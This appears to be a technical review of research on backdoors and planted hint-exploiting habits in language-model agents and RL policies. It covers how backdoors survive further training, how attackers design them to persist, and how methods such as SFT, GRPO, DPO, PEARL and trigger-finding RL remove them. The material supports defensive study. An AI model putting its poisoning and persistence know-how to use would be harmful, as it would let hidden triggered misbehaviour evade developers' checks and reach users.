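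Zhan and colleagues state several limits. Their adapters changed strength and compatibility together to some extent, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two causes. The formula behind compatibility describes one small step, while the gradients change over thousands of updates. They tested only one agent framework and one malicious action, and the variants came from the earlier version of the experiment with overlapping data. The researchers measured compatibility on the same clean data they then used for SFT, but an outside attacker would have to guess that data.

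Evidence conflicts on whether longer implantation helps a backdoor survive later training. The Llama researchers saved copies of their 70B models at points from 100 to 1,600 steps into implantation. The backdoor generally survived ordinary SFT better in later copies, although the early ones already followed the trigger perfectly. For 15 other backdoors in the 8B model, extra implantation past a certain point did not improve survival further.

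### Full weights, adapters and passwords

Those 15 backdoors came from a follow-up study, in which the same researchers looked for ways to build more durable model organisms. The implanted behaviours included insulting the user, mentioning cats and answering in Spanish. The researchers implanted each one either by training all of the model's weights or by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrix W and learns a smaller addition to it:

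$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is the rank. In this model d is 4,096, so at rank 64 the addition has about 3% as many trainable numbers as W, and at rank 2,048 it has as many as W.

Backdoors implanted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those implanted by training all the weights, with both pirate and ordinary answers. As the LoRA rank increased, they became almost as durable. The implantation method can't explain the conflict between the agent experiments, however, because Zhan and colleagues and Boisvert and colleagues both trained all the weights.

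Even the more durable backdoors weakened somewhat. In the best model organisms, pirate SFT reduced the implanted behaviour by about 25% on average by the time it had lowered the maths score by 10%. A developer could reduce both the behaviour and the score by 10% without any training, by returning a useless answer to one prompt in ten. SFT did better than that, but not by enough that a developer would want to rely on it.

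Behaviours that came only from a system prompt were the most fragile. When the same prompt was present throughout pirate SFT, the models stopped following it without losing any maths ability. The researchers think the models learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. Behaviours held up better if the prompt was present only during testing, but a different kind of untargeted training still removed them.

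The study also looked at password locking, in which a model misbehaves unless its prompt contains a password. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to Olympiad maths problems unless it was given the password. They made three versions, varying the number of training examples with the password, then trained each version on a weaker model's answers without the password. The fewer password examples a version had been trained on, the harder it was to restore its full performance, and the same pattern appeared with the 15 backdoors. The researchers' best guess is that training a model on the good behaviour alongside the bad makes the good behaviour easier to restore later.

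Researchers often add password data so they can check that the model still has the ability it is hiding. If this data also makes the ability easier to recover, a removal method will look more effective on these models than it would on a model without a password.

The researchers found no clear difference in how long the behaviour lasted between triggers that were meaningless strings and triggers related to the behaviour. It did last longer when the trigger openly asked for it, such as a request to mention cats, probably because a model that follows instructions would tend to comply with such a request anyway.

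### Model size

*Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors in larger models were more robust to RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but its comparison of sizes didn't include SFT. In the Llama replication, which used only SFT, the backdoors in the 8B model were if anything more durable than those in the 70B model. Earlier attempts with small models had suggested that backdoors were more durable in larger models.

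A more systematic comparison left the Llama researchers unsure whether model size affects robustness to SFT. They implanted two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and then applied pirate SFT. When they used a learning rate of 0.00003 for both implanting and removal, larger models seemed more robust, with some exceptions. At a rate of 0.00005, the trend disappeared.

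The agents in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment show no trend with model size either, since the original backdoor survived clean SFT best in the middle-sized model. The 30B model is hard to compare with the others because it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

Model size had a clearer effect in the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues. After the whole pipeline, the ASR of the company-path backdoor was about seven times as high at 4B as at 0.6B. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. But most of the difference was already there after SFT, and each model kept more than nine tenths of its ASR from then to the end of RL. For the rare-string trigger, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models kept about 68%, 59% and 80%. These results show that larger models end up with stronger backdoors, but they are only weak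 evidence that larger models lose less of them during preference training and RL.

Implantation by SFT shows a similar effect. With 200 poisoned records, Boisvert and colleagues reached an ASR of 47% in a 3B agent and over 99% in 7B, 14B and 32B agents. If larger models learn the backdoor more thoroughly from the same data, then in studies that use the same amount of poisoned data for every model, backdoors may appear to survive better in larger models because they were stronger before the later training began.

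### Rules and demonstrations

In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned documents that stated the rule in prose worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. The table gives the 4B model's ASR over 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Kind of document | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
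| company path | prose rule | 92.0% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| company path | demonstration | 3.3% | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) |
| rare string | prose rule | 13.1% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| rare string | demonstration | 0.2% | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) |

For both triggers, the worst run with prose rules had a higher ASR than the best run with demonstrations, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues propose that a model trained on demonstrations learns a pattern of response, which later chat training can overwrite, while a model trained on prose learns something more like a belief about what a situation requires. Clean training shows the model how to use its tools but never contradicts that belief.

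It isn't clear that the demonstrations produced a backdoor that later training erased. The demonstrations were sample conversations in 32 public chat formats. None matched the finished agent's format, because a real attacker wouldn't know which one the developer would choose. The models may have learned the behaviour in those formats and failed to carry it over to a new one. Testing them in the original formats would help separate these explanations. The prose documents also came in 50 styles, compared with only 20 for the demonstrations, which may have helped the prose rules generalise.

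The losses that decided whether the backdoors survived came before RL. The company-path backdoor from demonstrations had an attack success rate of 3.3% after SFT and 3.2% after RL, so RL had almost nothing left to remove and barely changed what remained.

The order of training data can also matter. Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to implant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, even though only those at the beginning were followed by clean training. Implanting the backdoor at the end took fewer poisoned examples when the model had first trained on 1,000 clean examples instead of 10,000. Clean training can apparently make a model harder to poison as well as weaken an existing backdoor.

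### Which weights later training changes

A backdoor should last longer if it depends on weights that later training hardly changes. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested this with models that control robots from camera images and spoken-style instructions. When they fine-tuned such a model on clean tasks, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce the robot's movements.

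They then implanted a backdoor in different sets of weights, using an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger, and fine-tuned each model on clean tasks in simulation. Afterwards, the average attack success rate was 10.8% when the backdoor was in the weights that change most, 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model, and 95.3% when it was in the weights that change least.

ASR is defined unusually here. It measures how far the model's success rate with the trigger falls below that of a normal model, adjusted for any loss of success without the trigger. A model that has become worse at everything can therefore get a positive score. On one set of tasks, the model with the backdoor in the fast-changing weights succeeded 76.0% of the time without the trigger and 77.5% with it. Its ASR is 15.3%, even though the trigger evidently did no harm and the true figure for behaviour that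 depends on the trigger is probably close to zero. The gap between this model and the 95.3% result is therefore probably larger than the ASR figures suggest.

It is less certain that fine-tuning erased the missing backdoors, because Zhou and colleagues report this comparison only after fine-tuning. The parts of the model that produce movements don't process the image themselves, so training a backdoor into those parts alone might never have linked the mug to the behaviour. The weaker result for the whole-model backdoor is better evidence of erasure, because that model could have learned the link in any of its parts.

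This finding may not carry over directly to language models, which have no separate component for producing movements. The experiment also used imitation learning for the clean training, so it doesn't show which weights would stay unchanged under training with a task reward.

### Backdoors that attackers design to survive

An attacker who expects further training can prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues made their backdoors more durable at every model size without access to the developer's training data. When they combined their method with one from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, the 7B agent's attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning was 100%, compared with 40% for the original. They ran that test only on the earlier, overlapping data.

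The robot experiments had a similar outcome. After clean fine-tuning in simulation, the backdoor that Zhou and colleagues designed to last had an average ASR of 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for an earlier robot backdoor. On a real robot arm, the figures were 79.8% and 36.6%.

The usual tests of ability showed little sign of this, because Zhan and colleagues' strengthened agents resolved about as many software issues as the originals. A developer might have seen clean SFT cut the original 7B backdoor's ASR by four fifths and adopted it as a safeguard. An agent with the strengthened backdoor would still have obeyed the trigger about three times in four after that training.

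## Can a reward be designed to remove the behaviour?

A developer who knows the trigger can put it in every training prompt and choose a reward that heavily penalises misbehaviour. This sets q to 1 and makes r₀−r₁ large in the expression for how hard RL pushes against a behaviour, q · p(1−p)(r₀−r₁). But p(1−p) is close to zero if the model misbehaves almost every time the trigger appears, and much of the work on reward design tries to overcome this problem. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has to find it first, and RL can help with that too.

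### Five methods against planted habits

The ongoing study of hidden objectives compared five ways of removing a hint-following habit when the developer knows the cue. The researchers planted three such habits in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. The hint was code that appeared to show the grading rule, XML metadata that named an answer, or the opinion of a made-up authority. After the habits were planted, the models followed the hint on between 98.5% and 100% of questions. To remove the habits, the researchers trained the models on questions that still contained the hints, but with the correct answers as the target.

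The table shows how many percentage points each method took off the exploit rate, averaged over one to three training runs.

| Model | Hint | SFT | GRPO | PPO | Self-distillation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | grading code | 63 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | metadata | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | authority | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | grading code | 93 | 53 | 50 | 70 | 3 |
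| Llama-3.2-3B | metadata | 88 | 57 | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | authority | 94 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | grading code | 89 | 0 | 2 | – | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | metadata | 88 | 1 | 1 | – | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | authority | 90 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |

SFT worked in every case. In GPT-OSS-20B, it did more than undo the implanting. The model followed the hints on about 10% of questions after SFT, compared with 88.5% to 98% before the behaviour was implanted.

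RL was much less predictable, with large differences between runs that the averages don't show. GRPO reduced the grading-code habit by 82 and 77 points in two Llama runs and did not reduce it in a third. PPO reduced the metadata habit by 98, 32 and 96 points. Neither method weakened the authority habit in any model.

#### Runs with no signal

According to the training logs, every RL run that failed did so because all the attempts at each question followed the hint, which left every attempt with zero advantage at every step.

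The researchers tried to produce more varied attempts by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. They drew 30 groups of eight attempts and counted the groups in which at least one attempt ignored the hint. At a temperature of 1.0, no group did. At 2.0, two groups did for one Llama model, three for another, and none for Qwen.

This test doesn't predict which runs succeed. The Llama model with seed 42 had no contrast in 30 groups at a temperature of 1.0, yet GRPO with that seed reduced two of the habits by more than 80 points. Finding none in 30 groups is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and a training run includes many more groups. A run may succeed if a few contrasting groups turn up early, which would explain why the seed matters so much.

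Training at high temperature also gave erratic results. It never removed the grading-code habit. At a temperature of 1.5, GRPO removed the metadata habit completely with eight attempts per question but not at all with sixteen. The researchers suggest that extra attempts dilute the signal. That is possible, but larger groups should contain contrasting attempts more often, so chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

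#### Why DPO barely changed the answers

DPO doesn't need contrast among the model's own attempts, because the developer supplies a better answer, y_w, and a worse one, y_l. Its loss depends on how far training has moved the two apart:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, π_ref is the model before DPO, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. Suppose the planted model gives the correct answer with a probability of one in a trillion, and DPO raises this to one in a million. With β at 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.000001 and training practically stops, even though the model still follows the hint 99.9999% of the time.

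The researchers call this margin saturation. It fits their observation that the loss fell normally while the exploit rate did not change. It may not be the full explanation, because saturation should matter less when β is small, and DPO also failed at β = 0.01. In 36 combinations of settings, models and habits, DPO never lowered the exploit rate by more than 0.6 points. Nobody has explained its one success, on the metadata habit in GPT-OSS-20B.

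#### How far the comparison goes

The researchers caution that the study favours SFT. The cleanup questions came from the same test as the planting questions and contained the same hints, so SFT could directly overwrite the model's learned answers. A developer who knew less about the fault would have less suitable data. The habits were also simple, with a short cue triggering a single wrong letter.

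They also suggest that a KL penalty may have limited RL's effect. The penalty probably didn't cause the complete failures, because in those runs the reward never began to change the model.

### Starting from partway through a bad answer

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* uses prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning (PEARL), which trains a model to recover from misbehaviour by starting training attempts after the misbehaviour has begun.

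The researchers first planted a habit of following hints to wrong answers. In one of their examples, the question is how to stop people in a psychology experiment from worrying about being judged. The correct option is D, and a hint says that a senior researcher at MIT favours E. The planted model reasons sensibly for a while, remarks that it has noticed the hint, and picks E. PEARL then works as follows:

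1. The researchers sample 50 responses to each hinted question from the planted model and store the ones that choose the wrong answer in the hint.
2. They can give the model a short SFT warm-up on correct answers, although PEARL doesn't always need it.
3. During RL, the model sees each question in three forms. One is the question alone. The other two also include the beginning of a stored response, cut off at a random point in its first 256 tokens.
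4. The model writes four continuations of each form. A continuation earns 1 for the correct answer and −1 for the answer in the hint. The researchers discard any that end in another wrong answer.
5. The update compares continuations only with others of the same form, and changes only the probabilities of tokens that the model wrote itself.

PEARL calculates advantages with GRPO's formula and limits them to between −2 and 2. Comparing continuations separately from fresh attempts can give a recovery a larger advantage. Suppose all four fresh attempts are correct, but only one of four continuations recovers from a bad opening. The recovery gets an advantage of +1.73 when compared with just the other three continuations. If all eight attempts were in one group, it would get +0.77, the same as each of the easy fresh attempts.

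The method draws on two earlier findings. Safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, so a model that gets past a safe opening may still misbehave. In imitation learning, a learner does better if it trains on the situations in which it actually makes mistakes. Once ordinary GRPO has mostly suppressed a behaviour, the model rarely enters such situations and has little chance to learn to recover from them.

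#### Results

The researchers tested each model on 200 new questions, with and without a hint. The exploit rate is how often the hint changes the model's answer to the planted one, counting only questions the model answers correctly without a hint. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs for the removal methods.

| Model state | GPT-OSS-20B: correct, no hint | Correct, hint | Exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: correct, no hint | Correct, hint | Exploit rate |
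|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 | 43.0 | 26.1 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 19.8 |
| With planted habit | 45.5 | 14.0 | 70.3 | 46.8 | 9.7 | 71.9 |
| SFT | 57.2 | 51.1 | 5.9 | 47.4 | 45.6 | 3.9 |
| SFT from bad openings | 56.8 | 48.5 | 8.4 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8 | 31.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | 56.1 | 50.8 | 6.6 | 25.1 | 1.3 | 74.8 |
| GRPO after SFT warm-up | 56.0 | 48.6 | 7.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
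| PEARL | 58.7 | 55.4 | 2.0 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 1.6 |

An earlier version of the work, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* by He, Jiang and colleagues, reported almost the same exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B: 6.0% after SFT, 6.3% after GRPO and 1.7% after PEARL.

PEARL's advantage on GPT-OSS-20B is consistent but small. In a typical run, the hint changed about two correct answers after PEARL and about seven after SFT or GRPO. Bad openings alone don't explain the advantage, because SFT on the same openings, with a correction and the right answer as the target, had an exploit rate of 8.4%, no better than ordinary SFT. PEARL used up to three times as many attempts as GRPO, which might explain some of the advantage.

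Gradient ascent trains a model to make the planted responses less likely. It had the lowest exploit rate on Qwen3-4B, 0.6%, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of hinted questions correctly.

### Why GRPO failed in one study and worked in the other

On GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO lowered the rate of the planted habits in the hidden-objectives study by at most half a percentage point, but it cut the exploit rate in the PEARL experiments from 70.3% to 6.6%. The most likely reason for the difference is how often each model misbehaved before GRPO. The hidden-objectives model followed the hint at least 98.5% of the time, so GRPO had almost no good attempts to compare with the bad ones. The PEARL model still got 14% of hinted questions right, so many of its groups of attempts probably contained both good and bad ones.

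This is an inference, since no one has varied the strength of the habit in the same model while keeping everything else fixed. The studies also used different questions, rewards and definitions of the exploit rate. However, He and colleagues give the same explanation in a related experiment. They gave a model a version of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor that worked on 100% of initial attempts, and used an SFT warm-up before RL because RL would otherwise have had no differences in reward to learn from.

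Qwen3-4B fits the pattern less well. Its planted habit had nearly the same exploit rate as GPT-OSS-20B's, yet plain GRPO left that rate at 74.8% and roughly halved the model's accuracy without a hint. The researchers attribute the collapse to a lack of variation between attempts, and an SFT warm-up prevented it. But a complete lack of variation would have left the model unchanged, and this model got much worse.

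The reward may have contributed to the collapse. GRPO gave −0.2 for a wrong answer other than the planted one, whereas PEARL discarded such attempts. In a group without a correct answer, GRPO therefore rewarded other wrong answers more than the planted one. This could have reduced the model's accuracy, but it should also have lowered the exploit rate. The exploit rate didn't fall, so the collapse remains partly unexplained.

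It is also unclear how well PEARL would work on a behaviour that appears every time. The beginning of a bad response should make a bad ending more likely, so it may not create contrast. In the sleeper-agent experiment, PEARL also had the SFT warm-up.

### When the developer doesn't know the trigger

A general reward for good behaviour can remove a fault that shows up in ordinary answers. In another PEARL experiment, GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 30% of the time after being fine-tuned on insecure code. Further training rewarded the model according to another model's ratings of its answers to general safety questions. Of 800 test answers, two were harmful after GRPO and one after PEARL. A backdoor is harder to remove this way, because its behaviour doesn't appear without the trigger.

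#### Training against a different fault

A reward aimed at one fault may still affect another. The model in the sleeper-agent experiment both followed hints and had the backdoor for writing vulnerable code. He et al. trained it only on questions with hints. SFT cut hint-following from 89.9% to 0.8% but left the code backdoor active on 86.0% of triggered prompts. The backdoor rate was 41.5% after GRPO with a warm-up and 46.5% after PEARL.

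Those last figures are close to the rate for the original model, which had no backdoor and wrote code that counted as vulnerable 45.5% of the time. So RL that did not involve the backdoor seems to have removed nearly all of its effect, quite unlike the results of the agent experiments.

The backdoor may have been unusually easy to disturb because the planted model was badly damaged, answering only 20.4% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 53.7% for the original. But SFT also repaired most of that damage, and it didn't remove the backdoor. The result also depended on how much of the model training could change. When the researchers trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights, the backdoor still worked on 89.5% of triggered prompts after GRPO and 87.5% after PEARL. A developer couldn't count on this effect, but it deserves a proper test.

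#### Rewarding a model for naming its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used RL to find the trigger and SFT to remove the backdoor. They assumed that the developer knows what the backdoor does, such as making a model comply with harmful requests, but not what triggers it.

A model that has learned to misbehave after a trigger usually can't name the trigger from a description of the misbehaviour. This is a case of the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Shen and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on reversed copies of the training examples, with the response as the input and the prompt as the target. This barely improved the model's ability to name the trigger, even when they allowed it 200 guesses.

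They then added GRPO. In each attempt, the model reads a description of the suspected backdoor and a request that it would normally refuse, reasons about what might set the backdoor off, and proposes one trigger. The researchers add the proposal to ten other requests, give these to a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and have a judge model count how often it misbehaves. For a proposed trigger s, the reward is:

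$$R(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{ASR}}(s)\,\big(1+R_{\text{length}}(s)\big)$$

R_ASR is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal works. R_length is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and drops quickly after that, because real triggers tend to be short. A one-token proposal that works on eight requests gets a reward of 0.8, while an equally effective 20-token proposal gets about 0.61. A proposal that never works gets no reward, even if it is short.

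At first, almost every proposal received a reward near zero, so GRPO again had very little difference in reward to learn from. To address this, Shen and colleagues kept a store of unusually good proposals and replaced 10% of the model's own proposals with them at each step. In a run without the store, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times, but the reward never rose above about 0.3.

The success score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the best of five guesses matched the real trigger. Across five backdoors, it was at most 0.008 after either kind of SFT and between 0.54 and 1.00 after RL. The 0.54 score understates the result, because that trigger was a character repeated ten times and the model proposed five repetitions, which were enough to set off the backdoor.

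The researchers call this self-awareness, but it could also be a search, because training tests every proposal on the poisoned model and reinforces those that work. The model's knowledge does seem to guide the search, since RL failed without the SFT on reversed examples. For the code backdoor, the model also found ordinary phrases that produced vulnerable code but weren't the planted trigger.

To remove the backdoors, the researchers attached the five best proposals to requests, paired these requests with safe responses, and ran SFT on the pairs and the original training data. The table shows the ASR before and after SFT, along with scores on XSTest, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

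| Backdoor behaviour | ASR (%) | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.4 → 4.7 | 58.8 → 54.8 |
| Same, learned from harmless-looking examples | 67.3 → 5.1 | 86.8 → 70.4 |
| Ignores limits on topic in the system prompt | 85.4 → 4.9 | 69.6 → 59.2 |
| Writes gibberish | 100.0 → 4.5 | 88.4 → 88.8 |
| Writes vulnerable code | 53.6 → 0.0 | – |

The success of the SFT depended mostly on finding the right trigger. The ASR stayed between 36% and 100% when the same SFT used triggers from a gradient-based search or guesses that the model made before RL. A developer could also use the proposals to screen incoming prompts without changing the weights. Such a filter classified between 89% and 100% of test prompts correctly.

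The method requires access to the poisoned training data, because both the reversed examples and the final SFT use it. A company that had unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still have it, but a developer who had downloaded someone else's weights usually wouldn't.

### Earlier work on game and control policies

Researchers had already used a reward to remove backdoors from agents that play games or control simulated bodies. The attacker usually implants these backdoors through RL, by rewarding the agent for a bad action whenever a trigger, such as a small grey square, appears on the screen. Many RL agents have a value function, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come, and the attacker's rewards train it to give high estimates when the trigger is present. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) made use of this side effect.

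BIRD therefore looks for a small, compact change to the agent's observations that raises those estimates as much as possible. It then applies the change while the agent plays for the real reward. If the agent's score drops by at least 90% of the possible range, BIRD classifies the agent as backdoored.

Retraining on the real reward with the recovered trigger present wasn't enough, because the recovered trigger rarely matched the real one exactly. Chen and colleagues found that the two triggers activated many of the same neurons, so they reset the 10 to 30 most active ones to zero before retraining. They also limited the KL divergence from the old policy to keep the agent playing well without the trigger. For one StarCraft team, the win rate with the real trigger was 90.7% after retraining with the reset and 6.7% without it.

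The table gives the average score over five policies in the Atari games, and the average win rate in the other two environments.

| Environment | No trigger, before | Trigger, before | Trigger, after clean fine-tuning | Trigger, after BIRD | No trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 11 | 269 | 320 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 21 | 543 | 529 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 | 13,389 |
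| StarCraft team | 93.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| Simulated sumo | 28.9% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 27.2% |

Further training in the clean environment left these backdoors almost untouched, as task-reward RL did in most of the language-model agents. Here the backdoor badly hurt the agent's real reward, so the reward could have discouraged it if the trigger had been present. Clean training therefore probably failed because the trigger was missing.

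The best-known alternative at the time filtered the agent's observations, mapping each to a nearby "safe" one, without changing the agent itself. Chen and colleagues found that this helped against the trigger but cut the agent's normal Breakout score from 298 to 142. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a 2024 post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, also criticises the computing time that filtering needs and introduces another defence.

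BIRD doesn't transfer directly to language models. It depends on a value function that the attacker has trained, and GRPO doesn't use one. A backdoor learned by imitation also leaves no inflated reward estimates to search for.

### What each method needs and what it costs

The next table compares the main methods by what the developer must know or have and how well the model performs ordinary tasks afterwards.

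| Method | What the developer needs | Ordinary ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers | the cue and good answers to prompts that contain it | about the same as before removal, or better |
| GRPO after SFT warm-up | the same, plus a way to score answers | down 6 points on Qwen3-4B, up 10.5 on GPT-OSS-20B |
| PEARL | the cue, a way to score answers and stored bad responses | up 3 points on Qwen3-4B and 13 on GPT-OSS-20B |
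| RL to name the trigger, then SFT | the backdoor's effect and the poisoned training data | general knowledge within 1 point, but up to 16 points worse on XSTest |
| BIRD | a clean environment and the agent's value function | up to 13% lower scores in the Atari games above |

Some of the gains from SFT, GRPO and PEARL are recovery, because planting the habit had made both models worse. Qwen3-4B solved 53.8% of questions without a hint before the habit was planted and 49.7% after PEARL, so it didn't fully recover.

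The developer may not need to know the exact cue. He et al. ran SFT on one format of hint at a time, such as metadata alone, and the model then followed hints in the other formats less than 5% of the time. This generalisation helps when the unknown hints resemble the known one, but SFT on hints left the code backdoor largely in place.

Having to know a backdoor's effect is less demanding than having to know its trigger, but it is still a lot to require. Shen and colleagues wrote a separate description and judging prompt for most of their backdoors, and they acknowledge that the RL requires far more resources than traditional defences. A developer with no specific suspicion would have to repeat the search for each kind of misbehaviour that seemed worth checking, and would still miss any that nobody had thought of.

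## Which rewards and auxiliary objectives preserve a conditional behaviour?

Developers can protect a conditional behaviour during RL by adding terms to the training objective or by choosing a reward that covers the condition. Each method mainly protects behaviour on the inputs it acts on, and none distinguishes a useful habit from a backdoor. A KL penalty acts on the RL prompts, so it does little to protect a behaviour whose cue never appears in them. Training on stored demonstrations of the behaviour, or on RL tasks that include the cue and reward the right response, should protect it better.

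The two added terms fit into one objective, which training tries to maximise:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim M}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

D is the set of RL prompts, M is a set of stored demonstrations, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model after imitation training. The weights β and λ set the strength of the KL penalty and the imitation term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the first two terms in this form and presents the penalty as a way to stop a model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. The last term is SFT on examples from M, and it is the only term that uses inputs from outside D.

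### How a KL penalty holds a behaviour in place

Suppose an agent has learned by imitation to ask for confirmation before deleting files, and does so on 95% of the relevant prompts. Asking lowers its average reward by 0.1, because some training tasks time out before anyone answers. The agent also solves a new kind of task on 20% of attempts, and each solution earns a reward of 1.

Without the imitation term, the optimal policy's odds of giving a response are the reference odds times e^(Δ/β), where Δ is how much that response changes the reward. Δ is −0.1 for asking and +1 for solving the new task.

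| β | Asks before deleting | Solves the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 0.04 | 61% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 65% |
| 1 | 95% | 40% |

A weight of 0.1 keeps most of the habit and still lets the agent learn the new task. This works because the penalty for asking is much smaller than the reward for a solution. If the penalty were also 1, the habit would practically disappear at a weight of 0.1. A weight of 1 would preserve most of it, but the agent would solve only 40% of the new tasks.

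The calculation assumes a fixed reference model. If developers periodically replace it, as DeepSeek-AI did, the penalty then pulls the model towards the weakened habit instead of the original one. With β at 0.1, the rate of asking would fall from 95% to 87% after the first full round, 72% after the second and 49% after the third.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the reverse form, used in the objective above, favours responses that are likely under the reference model. The forward form, which swaps the two models, favours covering the reference model's full range of responses. Suppose the reference model gives a response 5% of the time and RL reduces this to 0.01%. The reverse divergence is only about 0.05, while the forward divergence is about 0.26. The usual penalty therefore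 only weakly protects behaviour that the model shows occasionally.

#### A robot that found a shortcut

Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related penalty in *PAC-ACT*, using a simulated robot arm that had to touch four regions of a rubber ring. The arm had learned from 800 demonstrations to follow the ring's inner edge. It succeeded in 60% of trials after imitation learning and in all 50 trials after RL.

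Their method has two retention terms. One penalises divergence between successive versions of the policy, and the other lowers the reward when the arm's actions differ from those of the frozen imitation policy. In an ablation, they rewarded only full success and set the weight of the first term to zero. The success rate was 22.0% over the whole run and 72.7% in its final part, compared with an eventual 100% when the term was active. Videos and sampled movements showed the arm touching several boundaries directly instead of following the edge. This shortcut could still earn the reward, so anyone looking only at the success rate would have missed much of the change.

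The result is weaker evidence for a penalty towards the imitation policy than it may seem. The ablated term limits how far the policy moves in each update, but not how far it can move over many updates. The penalty towards the frozen policy apparently remained active in both runs, and it did not prevent the shortcut.

#### When the penalty gets in the way

A KL penalty can also preserve mistakes that RL should correct. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) used RL to train a small model on eight-digit numbers after pretraining it on shorter ones. Under the standard penalty, the model's chance of getting certain critical tokens right often fell back to its initial level. A penalty that was weaker where the original model was uncertain worked much better.

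Removing the penalty improved a navigation robot in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), probably because the robot could then adapt to obstacle arrangements that were rare in its earlier training. The researchers instead used clipping and froze part of the network. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers that report better results for language models without a penalty. These results concern performance on the new task, so they don't show that dropping the penalty is safe for other behaviours.

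### Skills that fade where RL does not go

The usual penalty compares the two models on text that the model generates during training, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Work on games and robots shows how much ability an agent can lose in situations that training doesn't reach.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into close situations, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it reaches only after some progress. A pretrained agent may already handle the far situations well, but while it practises the close ones, updates to shared weights can damage its skill in the far ones. The agent gets no reward from the far situations until it reaches them, so nothing corrects the damage until then.

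Researchers pretrained an agent on Room 7 and later rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, then used RL to train it on the whole game. The agent's success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably before it reached that room in the full game. The rate began to recover once the agent got there, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level. A simulated robot arm that could already perform the last two stages of a four-stage task also lost that ability while learning the first two.

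Wołczyk and colleagues compared two retention losses that cover different situations:

$$L_{\text{stored}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big],\qquad L_{\text{visited}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big]$$

Here, s is a situation, π_* is the pretrained policy, and B is a store of situations from pretraining. The first loss is computed on situations from B, while the second, like the usual KL penalty, is computed only on situations the agent currently encounters.

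With the stored loss, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time, while plain RL was barely better than training from scratch. The visited loss failed completely on the robot task and in Montezuma's Revenge. It held the agent to its old actions in the early situations, which its pretraining had not covered.

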